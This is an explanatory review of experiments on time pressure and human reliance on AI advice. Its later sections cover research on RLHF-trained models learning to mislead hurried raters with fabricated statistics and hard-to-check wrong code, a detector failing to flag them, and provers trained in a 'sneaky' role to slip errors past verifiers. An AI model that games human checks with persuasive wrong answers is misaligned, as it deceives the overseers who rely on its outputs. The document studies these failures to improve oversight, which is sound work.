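Even when working at their own pace, people who asked a language model instead of searching missed most of its errors. A deadline could make this worse, because checking is the easiest step to skip. In most experiments that hurried people, they relied more on an AI's advice, but in some they relied on it less or showed no clear change.

The timing of the AI's answer may explain part of the difference. Advice-first help shows it before the rater decides, while answer-first help shows it after the rater has given an initial answer, which the rater can then revise.

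### Logic puzzles against the clock

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) tested both orders with and without a timer in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Participants prescribed medicine to sick aliens, using each alien's list of symptoms and its own rules linking symptoms to medicines. All the information was on the screen, so the task required no outside knowledge.

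More than one medicine could work. The best scored 1 point, an inferior one that still worked scored 0.5, and a wrong one scored 0. The researchers controlled the AI, which recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, for an average score of 0.70. It also named a symptom that supported its choice. People could easily confirm that a recommended medicine worked, but they had to check the others to confirm that it was the best.

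A soft timer counted down from 60 seconds on each puzzle, turned orange and then red, and continued into negative numbers. People with answer-first help got another 20 seconds to revise. A second clock showed the time left in the session. People without a timer also worked for 20 minutes but saw neither clock, so the experiment tested the effect of a visible countdown rather than a shorter session.

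In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked either with the timer throughout or without it. The table gives average results, with standard errors in parentheses. A standard error is how far chance alone typically moves an average.

| | No AI | Advice-first | Answer-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, no timer | 0.66 (0.06) | 0.77 (0.02) | 0.79 (0.02) |
| Score, timer | 0.51 (0.03) | 0.74 (0.01) | 0.76 (0.02) |
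| Seconds per puzzle, no timer | 86 (12) | 76 (6) | 79 (5) |
| Seconds per puzzle, timer | 44 (4) | 41 (2) | 55 (3) |
| Overreliance, no timer | – | 0.41 (0.04) | 0.36 (0.04) |
| Overreliance, timer | – | 0.59 (0.04) | 0.44 (0.05) |

With advice-first help, overreliance rose from 41% to 59% under the timer, too large an increase to put down to chance. With answer-first help, it rose from 36% to 44%, which could be chance. Under the timer, people with advice-first help accepted significantly more bad recommendations than people with answer-first help, but the two groups did not clearly differ without the timer.

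Overreliance rose 10 points more with advice-first help, but the standard error of that difference is about 8.5 points, so the result does not quite prove that the timer affected the two groups differently.

Swaroop and colleagues also defined overreliance more broadly than usual. They counted accepting a medicine that worked but was inferior, as well as accepting a wrong one, and half of the AI's bad recommendations were of the first kind. A hurried participant could confirm that such a medicine worked, take the half point and move on, so the 59% includes some reasonable shortcuts.

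The score with advice-first help fell only from 0.77 to 0.74, partly because the AI's recommendation was wrong or inferior on just 40% of puzzles. An 18-percentage-point rise in overreliance therefore affects about 7% of all puzzles, and people still earned half a point on some of those.

### What the help was worth under the timer

Without a timer, advice-first help raised the score from 0.66 to 0.77 and saved 10 seconds per puzzle. With the timer, it raised the score from 0.51 to 0.74 and saved 3 seconds. The gain was about twice as large under time pressure because hurried people did much worse without help. The advantage of people with advice over the AI alone fell from 7 points to 4. Both changes match the earlier worked example of short and long limits.

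Some of these differences are uncertain, partly because the researchers assigned only half as many people to work without AI as with it. The 23-point gain under the timer has a standard error of about 3 points, so AI help clearly raised scores in that condition. The 11-point gain without a timer has a standard error of about 6 points, and both time savings are smaller than their standard errors.

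Advice-first help looks much better when score and speed are combined. Under the timer, people scored about 65 points an hour with advice-first help, 50 with answer-first help and 42 alone. Without the timer, they scored about 36 an hour with either kind of help and 28 alone.

Measuring performance in points per hour rewards haste. Someone who accepted every recommendation after five seconds would score about 500 points an hour but contribute nothing, since the AI would have scored just as well alone. A developer who already has the AI's answers should care more about how much people improve on them.

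| | Puzzles per hour | Gain over the AI per puzzle | Gain over the AI per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice-first, timer | 88 | 0.04 | 3.5 points |
| Answer-first, timer | 65 | 0.06 | 3.9 points |
| Advice-first, no timer | 47 | 0.07 | 3.3 points |
| Answer-first, no timer | 46 | 0.09 | 4.1 points |

The differences in the last column are too small to separate from chance. With advice-first help, people finished nearly twice as many puzzles per hour when there was a timer, but their total improvement to the AI's answers stayed about the same. For a batch of 100 puzzles, people with answer-first help and no timer would add about 9 points to the AI's score in 2.2 hours, while people with advice-first help and a timer would add about 4 points in 1.1 hours.

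### Habits that outlast the timer

In their other experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people each work four five-minute shifts, alternating between shifts with and without the timer. Overreliance on advice-first help was 51% without the timer and 56% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

One likely reason is that people kept hurrying after the timer was removed. Those who began without a timer behaved differently in that first shift than in their later untimed shift, when they worked about as fast as they had with the timer. The later shifts were therefore a poor measure of unhurried behavior, so the researchers then ran the larger experiment with separate groups. Practice may also have made people faster.

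Raters who move from a tightly timed project to a relaxed one might likewise keep their old pace. But the experiment followed people for only 20 minutes, so it cannot show how long such a habit lasts.

Some people consistently relied on the AI more than others. In the larger experiment, participants who accepted many bad recommendations in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the last ten as well, with or without the timer. The researchers split participants into a more reliant half and a less reliant half based on their first ten minutes. Under the timer, both halves outscored people working alone in the last ten minutes, but only the less reliant half clearly outscored the AI by itself.

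Personality questionnaires did not reliably predict who would rely too much on the AI. A developer would learn more by planting a few wrong answers in a rater's early work.

Another group received a random mix of advice-first help, answer-first help and no help. On hard puzzles under the timer, the more reliant people in this group were 55% accurate with advice-first help and 70% accurate with answer-first help. On easy puzzles, answer-first help slowed them down without making them more accurate. Less reliant people did about as well with either order on hard puzzles, and were faster when the advice came first.

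A developer might therefore use answer-first help only for reliant raters on hard items. However, this analysis was exploratory, and the 15-point improvement comes from only about two dozen people. The experiment also didn't test a system that chose the order for each rater.

Showing advice on only some items can also make people more likely to follow it when it is wrong. Without a timer, people in the mixed group accepted more bad recommendations on their advice-first puzzles than people who got advice first on every puzzle. With the timer, this difference disappeared, perhaps because everyone was already relying heavily on the advice.

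### Experiments with mixed or opposite results

In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage. People worked alone, with a highly reliable automated aid, or with a less reliable one. When the aid's advice came before the inspection, time pressure lowered performance both with and without an aid. When the advice came afterwards, time pressure lowered performance only for people working alone.

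Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. This suggests that hurried people did not simply defer to the highly reliable aid, since doing so should have moved their performance toward the aid's own.

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) cites these experiments as evidence that people can rely less on automation when time is short. Performance scores alone can't support that conclusion, because scores fall whether people accept wrong advice or overrule right advice.

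An earlier experiment had nearly the opposite result. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, Rice and Keller (2009) found that people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. People under time pressure tended to follow the aid, and they matched or exceeded its performance. Following the aid helped because it was so reliable, but could have lowered performance if the aid had been wrong more often. Rosbach and colleagues also cite Rice and colleagues (2008) as finding more dependence on automation under time pressure.

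An aid can also fail to help when people are already good at the task. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) tested people with 5 or 10 seconds per image and, on half of the trials, an aid that was 85% reliable. Their accuracy was 83.7% with 5 seconds and 90.4% with 10. Across both limits, they were slightly less accurate with the aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%).

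The clearest contrary result comes from Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*. They used answer-first help and separately varied how long people could study the problem before their initial answer and how long they had for a final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. People followed the AI less when they had less time for the final decision. The effect of the time for studying the problem depended on the task.

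### Does it matter which step people hurry?

When people have less time to look at a problem, they get less information about it, which gives them a reason to trust the AI more. If the time for revising an answer is cut instead, they have less opportunity to act on the AI's advice.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) limited only viewing time. They showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether both photographs showed the same person. After the faces disappeared, people gave an initial answer, saw the decision of a simulated facial recognition system, and gave a final answer. The system was right 92.3% of the time, and participants knew this.

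The system improved accuracy at all three viewing times, especially when participants had seen the faces only briefly. But when the system was wrong, their final answers were less accurate than their initial ones at every viewing time. Participants could not look at the faces again after seeing the advice, so extra time to think would not have let them check it.

The effect may be modest. In an earlier, preregistered experiment with different faces, Hua and colleagues found the same pattern, but it was not statistically significant. They suspect that participants found those faces too easy to need much help. In the later experiment, each person saw only two wrong decisions at each viewing time, which is enough to show that people struggled to correct errors but gives only a rough measure for any one person.

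The table compares the experiments by the step that people had to hurry.

| Experiment | What people had less time for | When advice appeared | Effect of more time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues | The whole puzzle | Before deciding | More bad advice accepted |
| Swaroop and colleagues | The whole puzzle | After an initial answer | Small, uncertain increase in bad advice accepted |
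| Hua and colleagues | Seeing the faces | After an initial answer | Larger gain from the aid |
| Rieger and Manzey | Inspecting the image | Before inspection | Lower performance with or without an aid |
| Rieger and Manzey | Inspecting the image | After inspection | Lower performance only without an aid |
| Cao and colleagues | Studying the problem | After an initial answer | Depended on the task |
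| Cao and colleagues | Making the final decision | After an initial answer | Less following of the AI |

### Following advice can be the sensible choice

Trusting an AI more under time pressure is not necessarily a mistake. Hua and colleagues note that people typically get 20% to 30% of standard face-matching questions wrong. Suppose someone is right 75% of the time, the system is right 92.3% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree when exactly one of them is right:

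- The system is right and the person is wrong in 0.923 × 0.25 = 23.1% of cases.
- The person is right and the system is wrong in 0.077 × 0.75 = 5.8% of cases.

When the person and the system disagree, the system is therefore right about 80% of the time. If a short viewing time lowers the person's accuracy to 60%, that figure rises to 89%. In both cases the person would do best to accept every decision the system made, unless they could tell which ones were likely to be wrong.

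Participants accepted too many of the system's wrong decisions. Their final accuracy also stayed below the system's own, which means that they overruled some of its correct decisions.

With a less accurate AI, hurrying can change the best response to a disagreement. If a rater and an AI are both right 80% of the time on two-choice questions, each is equally likely to be right when they disagree. If hurrying lowers the rater's accuracy to 60%, the AI is right in 73% of disagreements. A sensible rater will then switch to the AI's answer more often, and so will accept more of its wrong answers.

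### Is it quicker to follow advice or ignore it?

When raters answer before seeing the AI's advice, ignoring it takes no extra work, while following it means changing their answer. When they see the advice first, accepting it can save them from solving the problem at all. Hurried people may choose whichever option takes less time, as the cost–benefit account of reliance would predict.

This fits the results of Cao and colleagues, whose participants generally stuck to their initial answers and changed them less often when they had little time. It also fits the larger rise in overreliance on advice-first help in the alien puzzles. Swaroop and colleagues offer a similar explanation based on anchoring, the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust away from it. People under time pressure may stop adjusting sooner.

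The luggage experiments fit this explanation less well. If accepting advice saved time, hurried people with a reliable aid should have accepted its advice and performed well, even when the advice came first. Perhaps people with 4.5 seconds to inspect an image looked at it for the full time anyway, so accepting the advice saved them no time.

But people behaved differently in a similar task, a simulated medical search that Rieger and Manzey studied in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*. According to Hua and colleagues, a highly reliable aid offset the harm from time pressure, and hurried people who had the aid searched less of the image. The aid seems to have replaced some of their own work. It is unclear why people in the luggage experiments did not benefit in the same way.

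### Counting agreement can mislead

Researchers also measure reliance in different ways. According to *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of such measures, some count how often people agree with an automated system, while others count only cases in which a person's initial answer differed from the system's. Under time pressure, people make more mistakes of their own, and some of those mistakes match the AI's, so counting agreement can overstate how much people rely on it.

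In a hypothetical example, a rater answers two-choice questions and never looks at the AI's answers, which are right 80% of the time. The rater is right 90% of the time when unhurried and 60% when hurried, and the rater's errors are unrelated to the AI's.

| | Unhurried | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Rater's accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Agreement with all the AI's answers | 74% | 56% |
| Agreement with the AI's wrong answers | 10% | 40% |
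| Answers changed because of the AI | 0% | 0% |

The AI had no influence on the rater. Even so, a researcher who measured overall agreement would conclude that time pressure reduced reliance by 18 points, and one who measured only agreement with wrong answers would conclude that overreliance had quadrupled.

The alien puzzles have the same problem, but it is probably smaller because participants chose among several medicines and were less likely to match a bad recommendation by accident. The timer lowered the score of people working alone from 0.66 to 0.51, so it caused more independent mistakes, and some of the 18-point rise in overreliance could come from those mistakes. The researchers could find out how much by counting how often people without AI chose the medicine that the AI would have recommended.

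Answer-first experiments avoid much of this problem because they record what a person thought before seeing the advice. Counting how often people ask for help doesn't measure how often they follow wrong advice. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues found that people planning simulated missile strikes used an automated tool more often under time pressure, but did not significantly change their problem-solving strategies. Similarly, a rater who consults an AI more often may still examine each answer just as carefully.

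### Pathologists with ten seconds

Trained experts might resist wrong advice better than online workers because they have more knowledge to rely on. Rosbach and colleagues tested this with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in a tissue image, which pathologists normally do quickly by eye. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) is a longer analysis of the same experiment.

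Each expert judged 20 images alone and judged them again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. They had ten seconds per image for half the images and no time limit for the others. The AI was a real model that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

The researchers measured the AI's influence in two ways. First, they looked at how often wrong advice overturned a right judgment. They counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one kind of DNA test needs samples with at least 25% tumor cells. Second, they measured how far the estimate moved toward the AI's, from 0 for no movement to 1 for copying the AI. An expert who estimated 20% alone, saw an AI estimate of 60% and then answered 40% would score 0.5.

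| | No time limit | 10-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone | 13.6 percentage points | 15.3 percentage points |
| Average error with the AI | 11.7 percentage points | 12.2 percentage points |
| Average movement toward the AI | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Right judgments overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error when this happened | 19.4 percentage points | 27.8 percentage points |

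Wrong advice overturned right judgments in about 7% of all assisted estimates, with or without the time limit. This figure is not comparable with the 59% overreliance in the alien puzzles, because the total includes images on which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. It would be higher as a share of only the cases in which an expert could have been misled.

Under the time limit, though, experts' estimates moved significantly further toward the AI's. Their average error in the overturned cases was 8 percentage points larger, but there were only 19 cases in each condition and the errors varied widely, so that difference could easily be due to chance. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the bias more severe without making it more frequent, but the evidence for greater severity is weak.

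People's estimates may have moved more toward the AI for another reason. The researchers compared each assisted estimate with one that the same person had made at least two weeks earlier. For images with a time limit, that earlier estimate was also hurried and tended to be less accurate. If people were less consistent when hurried, their estimates could change more between the two sessions even without the AI's influence.

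A statistical model that accounted for the direction of movement gave a similar result. Without a time limit, the experts' final answers gave a weight of 0.57 to their own earlier estimates and 0.41 to the AI's. Under the limit, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. But noisier initial estimates would also lower their apparent weight, so the change may not be entirely due to greater reliance on the AI. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) provide more direct evidence that time matters, since people in their experiment moved further from an AI's suggestion when they had longer to decide.

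Developers should choose a measure based on what the label records. If it only records whether a sample is above 25%, an expert who moves from 40% to 60% hasn't changed the label. But that change matters if a model will learn from the exact percentage, and counting overturned judgments would not capture it.

The two measures can lead to different conclusions about whether the AI helped. The AI reduced the experts' average error, but when experts crossed the 25% line to agree with it, they changed a right judgment to a wrong one 38 times and a wrong judgment to a right one 29 times.

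More experienced experts adjusted their estimates less toward the AI's, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. This gives them some protection from bad advice but can also make them ignore good advice.

Extra time does not guarantee that experts will fix an AI's mistakes, either. According to Swaroop and colleagues, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) found that people doing clinical annotation spent longer on items where the AI's suggestion was wrong, but were still less accurate on them than on items where it was right. Some of the items the AI got wrong may also have been harder for people. Unlike these annotators, the online fact-checkers spent about as long on ChatGPT's wrong verdicts as on its right ones.

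### Time pressure and money at stake

Raters can also feel pressure because a mistake will cost them money. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) compared this kind of pressure with a timer. In the study, 302 online workers decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, using answer-first help. People are right about 55% of the time on this task, barely better than chance. The researchers chose reviews so that the AI was right on half of them.

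Each person judged 24 reviews, eight under each of these payment rules:

- **Ordinary bonus:** 50 cents for each correct answer.
- **Penalty:** the same bonus, but a loss of 80 cents for each wrong answer.
- **Timer:** the 50-cent bonus only for correct answers given within 30 seconds.

The penalty made people spend 40% longer on their initial answer than under the ordinary bonus and 10% longer considering the AI's advice. The timer reduced the average review to about 20 seconds, compared with about 30 under the other rules, even though people could have used ten more seconds without losing the bonus. People solving alien puzzles with advice-first help also finished early, taking an average of 41 seconds out of the 60 allowed. A soft timer can thus make people use less time than they are allowed.

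Haduong and Smith measured how often people switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong, and how often they kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. If the timer had simply made people follow the AI more, they would have switched to right answers more often and kept their own right answers less often.

Some people received explanations with the AI's advice, either highlighted words that had influenced the AI or a short explanation written by ChatGPT. In both groups, people under the timer resisted wrong advice less often and also switched to right advice less often. The timer also made people who saw no explanation resist wrong advice less often, but it had little effect on how often they switched to right advice.

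Haduong and Smith suggest that anxious participants relied more on the AI, and one participant said they "just went with it" under the timer. But greater reliance cannot explain why people with explanations switched to right advice less often. They seem to have become worse at telling good advice from bad. For example, they may have skimmed the explanations and not noticed when one was unconvincing.

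The timer also slightly lowered overall accuracy. The size of this effect is unclear because the published table gives the same accuracy figures for all three explanation groups, while the text describes differences between them.

People took longer under the penalty, but their judgment did not reliably improve. They resisted wrong advice less often than under the ordinary bonus, both without explanations and with ChatGPT's explanations. With highlighted words, they resisted wrong advice about as often as under the ordinary bonus and switched to right advice more often. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

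Vasconcelos and colleagues reduced overreliance on AI by offering people more money for each maze, but people could check the AI's answer by following its suggested route. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little to check the AI's answer against, so spending longer may not help.

The experiment did not combine the penalty with the timer. Many commercial raters face both at once, since they can lose pay for poor or slow work. The penalty might make them use all the time they have, or it might add to the anxiety that makes people rush.

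## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy hurried checkers?

In the experiments described so far, people had different amounts of time to check an AI that stayed the same. But developers also use people's judgments to change the AI through RLHF. If raters approve an error because they have no time to find it, training can make errors of that kind more common.

### How a short check can shape a model

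The reward model in RLHF imitates human ratings, so it tends to give high scores to whatever raters approve in the time they have. Training makes obvious flaws rarer because answers with them score badly, but an answer whose flaw takes half an hour to find may score as well as a correct one, even if nobody intends to mislead anyone.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Hurried raters approve all the right answers, 10% of the obvious errors and 80% of the subtle ones. If training replaces 20 obvious errors with subtle ones, the raters will approve 14 more answers, even though the model still gets 60 right.

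| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Obvious errors approved | 3 of 30 | 1 of 10 |
| Subtle errors approved | 8 of 10 | 24 of 30 |
| All answers approved | 71 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| False positive rate | 27.5% | 62.5% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters approve as correct. Approval rises by 14 points even though the model has not improved. Raters with enough time to catch 90% of each kind of error would approve 64 answers both before and after training, so their ratings would not reward the change.

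### Approval rose and correctness barely did

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect with real raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a story and wrote an argument for its choice. The stories came from QuALITY, as in the debate experiments. In the other task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem from a collection called APPS. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's automated tests, an average of 34 per problem.

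The 35 people who judged the answers had three minutes for each one and could consult the story. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run the code on their own tests. Raters did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and no rater saw the same question twice.

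Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model was specific to the task and imitated people's judgments of arguments about the stories. The other was general and was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. The researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

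| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, raters ended up less accurate than chance.

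The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increases are not due to the trained model failing on different questions. Each comparison included about 100 such questions, and chance alone would rarely produce increases of 18 to 24 points in a sample of that size.

Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the reward, made more errors on the trained model's outputs, so the increase did not come from a few gullible people. The evidence that other raters would also make more errors is weakest for programs, because only ten people judged them.

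Raters also worked at least as hard on the trained model's outputs. They spent an average of 558 seconds on each of its programs, compared with 540 before training, and wrote slightly more tests. On the story questions they used all three minutes in both cases. That rules out laziness, but because of the three-minute limit, raters could not have spent longer even if the answers had become much harder to check.

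### How wrong outputs became harder to catch

Before training, the question-answering model often made errors that exposed its wrong answers. It might defend one answer and end up supporting the other, or invent evidence unrelated to the question. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, it made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and a rater cited the statistics as the reason for agreeing.

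The programs changed in ways that defeated the raters' shortcuts. Raters often began by looking for code likely to crash on unusual inputs, such as code that reads past the end of a list, and the trained model wrote less of it. Its wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Raters who could not follow the logic relied on tests instead, and these programs often passed simple tests.

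For one problem, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3%. But the trained model's program looked better on the rater's own tests, because it passed all of them and the untrained model's program failed the first.

A developer who spot-checks a few outputs could be fooled in the same way. Wen and colleagues therefore tried an automatic detector that looks for signs of bad behavior in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on this one.

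### Did the time limit cause the errors?

Wen and colleagues did not have anyone judge the outputs without a time limit, so they could not measure how much of the increase depended on the limit. Unhurried readers get most of the hard QuALITY questions right, which suggests that many of Wen's raters lacked time rather than ability, although the unhurried readers had not just read a persuasive argument for the wrong answer. Researchers could measure the limit's effect by having people judge outputs from before and after training, under both short and long limits. If training raised the false positive rate by 24 points at three minutes and by 5 points at thirty, most of the increase would depend on the short limit.

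The rewards did not come directly from hurried raters either. The task-specific reward model learned from judgments that Khan and colleagues had collected without a time limit for their debate experiments. Users of Chatbot Arena have no fixed limit, although Wen and colleagues say that people may spend only about a minute on such feedback. A model can therefore learn to mislead hurried people even from judgments made without a time limit.

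The programming reward comes closest to a quick human check. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing two. This rule's correlation with raters' judgments was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between raters. Actual correctness had a lower correlation with their judgments, at 0.49. Training with this reward led the model to produce wrong programs that passed quick checks.

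In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded models only for being correct. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than before. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always have this effect. The problem came from rewards that did not distinguish correct outputs from wrong ones that looked correct.

### A reward model that could not see the story

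Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind these results and found serious problems in the story task. The reward models scored each argument without seeing the story, so they could learn which arguments sounded right but could not check them. The model in training saw only the beginning of each story, which was not enough to determine the answer for about 86% to 88% of questions.

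A model trained to satisfy hurried checkers can raise its score by becoming more persuasive, but rarely by being right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code with the general reward model, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

The researchers then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model, and had it reason before choosing an answer. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas accuracy in the original experiment had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When they removed the full story but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, the reward did not rise while accuracy fell, as it had in the original experiment, so the missing text cannot fully explain the original result.

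Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the three training setups and did not collect new human ratings. Nobody has measured whether hurried raters would catch the errors of a model that is right 72% of the time.

The programming setup had milder faults. Its code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. But the reward came from running real tests, so it did not depend on how plausible a program looked. The programming result is therefore the stronger evidence, even though it comes from only ten raters.

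The original study's first author told Chandna and colleagues that the reward model had no access to the story because Khan's judges had none. But those judges had software that marked which quotes were genuine, and in debates they also heard from an opponent. In a longer reply, the original researchers said they had limited the information on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They also pointed out that they had never instructed the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded it for doing so.

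This defense is partly convincing, because a rater who has no time to open the source also has to judge an answer by how plausible it sounds. But the raters with three minutes could search the story, and they rejected more than half of the wrong answers the model gave before training. The reward model could not check anything. Hurrying a rater also doesn't explain why the model itself should see only part of the story. The story results therefore come from harsher conditions than hurried checking, and the increases of about 24 points may be larger than they would be in a system where the model can find the right answer and raters can sometimes recognize it.

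Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human approval can reward misleading answers, and *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides separate evidence that it can. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received a perfect satisfaction rating, and the model used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and selectively true statements on a shopping benchmark. The experiment did not test whether people with a deadline could spot the errors.

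### Correct solutions that are hard to check

Rewarding a model only for correct answers removes the incentive to please raters, but it can also produce solutions they cannot follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math problems and rewarded it whenever its final answer was right. The model became much more accurate, but it also began to solve each problem in several ways, which made its solutions longer. Late in training, much of the text was unintelligible.

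To find out how this affected checking, the researchers gave 75 raters a strict 45-second limit per solution and collected 15,983 judgments. Raters had to decide whether the whole solution was valid and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. The researchers warned them that they might not have time to read everything and told them to guess if time ran out. Each rater saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, so they could not gain by approving everything.

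Raters were less accurate on solutions from the trained model and took longer to judge them correctly. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that errors nearly doubled. Accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where a check is most useful.

Length alone could explain some of this. A person reading at ordinary speed covers about 170 words in 45 seconds, so reading a solution that works through the problem three times may take all the time allowed, leaving none to check it. More time would probably help with such a solution, since most adults can do grade-school math, but it would help less with unintelligible text. As in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, nobody judged the solutions without a time limit, so we do not know how much of the difficulty would have disappeared.

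Developers now train many reasoning models largely by rewarding correct answers. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated the reasoning written by one such model, DeepSeek R1, as harder to understand than summaries or explanations of it, or correct reasoning generated by an algorithm. These ratings are opinions about clarity and don't show whether people could find mistakes.

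Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested usefulness more directly, but with weak language models as the readers. They gave each weak model part of a stronger model's reasoning and recorded whether it could finish the problem. Across 12 reasoning models, the more accurate ones tended to write reasoning that helped the weak models less. The correlation was only −0.39, however, and the most helpful reasoning came from Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the three most accurate models.

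### Training a model against a weaker checker

Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding solutions that a much weaker model could check. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a small model, the verifier, estimates whether they are correct. In the version they tested on people, developers had spent about a thousand times less computing power on the verifier's initial training than on the prover's. The training worked like this:

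1. The researchers collected correct and incorrect solutions from the prover and trained the verifier to give the correct ones higher scores.
2. They told the prover to play either a helpful or a sneaky role. In the helpful role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly. In the sneaky role, it earned one for wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.
3. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training data, trained a new verifier from the same starting point, and returned to the second step.

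In its sneaky role, the prover gives the verifier difficult examples. Once a trick works in one round, the next verifier learns from it, so the prover has to find a different one. In its helpful role, the prover is then rewarded for writing correct solutions that a harder-to-fool verifier still accepts.

The exact reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for other solutions to the same problem:

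| Role | Solution | Reward if the score is above average | Reward if the score is below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Correct | Plus the difference from average | −1 |
| Helpful | Wrong | Minus the difference from average | −1 |
| Sneaky | Correct | Minus the difference from average | −1 |
| Sneaky | Wrong | Plus the difference from average | −1 |

A correct solution that the verifier finds unconvincing therefore loses a point, even in the helpful role. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness ahead of persuasiveness, but the verifiers did not steadily become harder to fool. The researchers suspect that the two roles developed different writing styles, so a verifier could tell them apart without looking for mistakes.

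The same 75 raters judged solutions from the helpful role, and over successive rounds they became both faster and more accurate. By the end, the solutions were about as easy to check as those from the model before training, and many more of them were correct. Training against a small verifier made solutions easier for people to check in 45 seconds, even though the reward used no human judgments.

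This method produced a less accurate model than rewarding correctness alone, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". According to OpenAI, it achieved about half the improvement. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracies as 60% with this method and 80% with correctness alone. A developer who never has people check the solutions would prefer the more accurate model. If people do check them, the choice depends on how harmful it is to let an error through.

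The method also needs problems with known answers, and Kirchner and colleagues tested it only on grade-school math. Its results depend on the size of the verifier. With one ten times smaller still, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive filler. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool from round to round, and the solutions were again hard to read.

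The evidence about sneaky solutions is much weaker. Raters became worse at judging them in later rounds, which suggests that the flaws had become subtler. But this result comes from an earlier pilot with only ten raters, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. Kirchner and colleagues warn that learning or fatigue may have affected the results. Fatigue could explain the decline more easily than learning, since practice should have made raters better.

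A separate check with GPT-4 supports the idea that the flaws became subtler. GPT-4 rated short portions of each wrong solution, and in later rounds the average portion scored higher while the worst one still scored poorly. This suggests that the later solutions contained fewer mistakes among more correct steps. Such solutions could be useful for training AI critics, but we can't tell from the pilot how often hurried people would miss the mistakes.

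### Separating solving from explaining

The legibility tax may arise because a model uses the same text to find an answer and to explain it. False starts and repetition may help the model find the answer, but they slow down anyone who has to check it. Kirchner and colleagues suggested using one model to find the answer and another to explain it, and Kim and Lee built a version of this.

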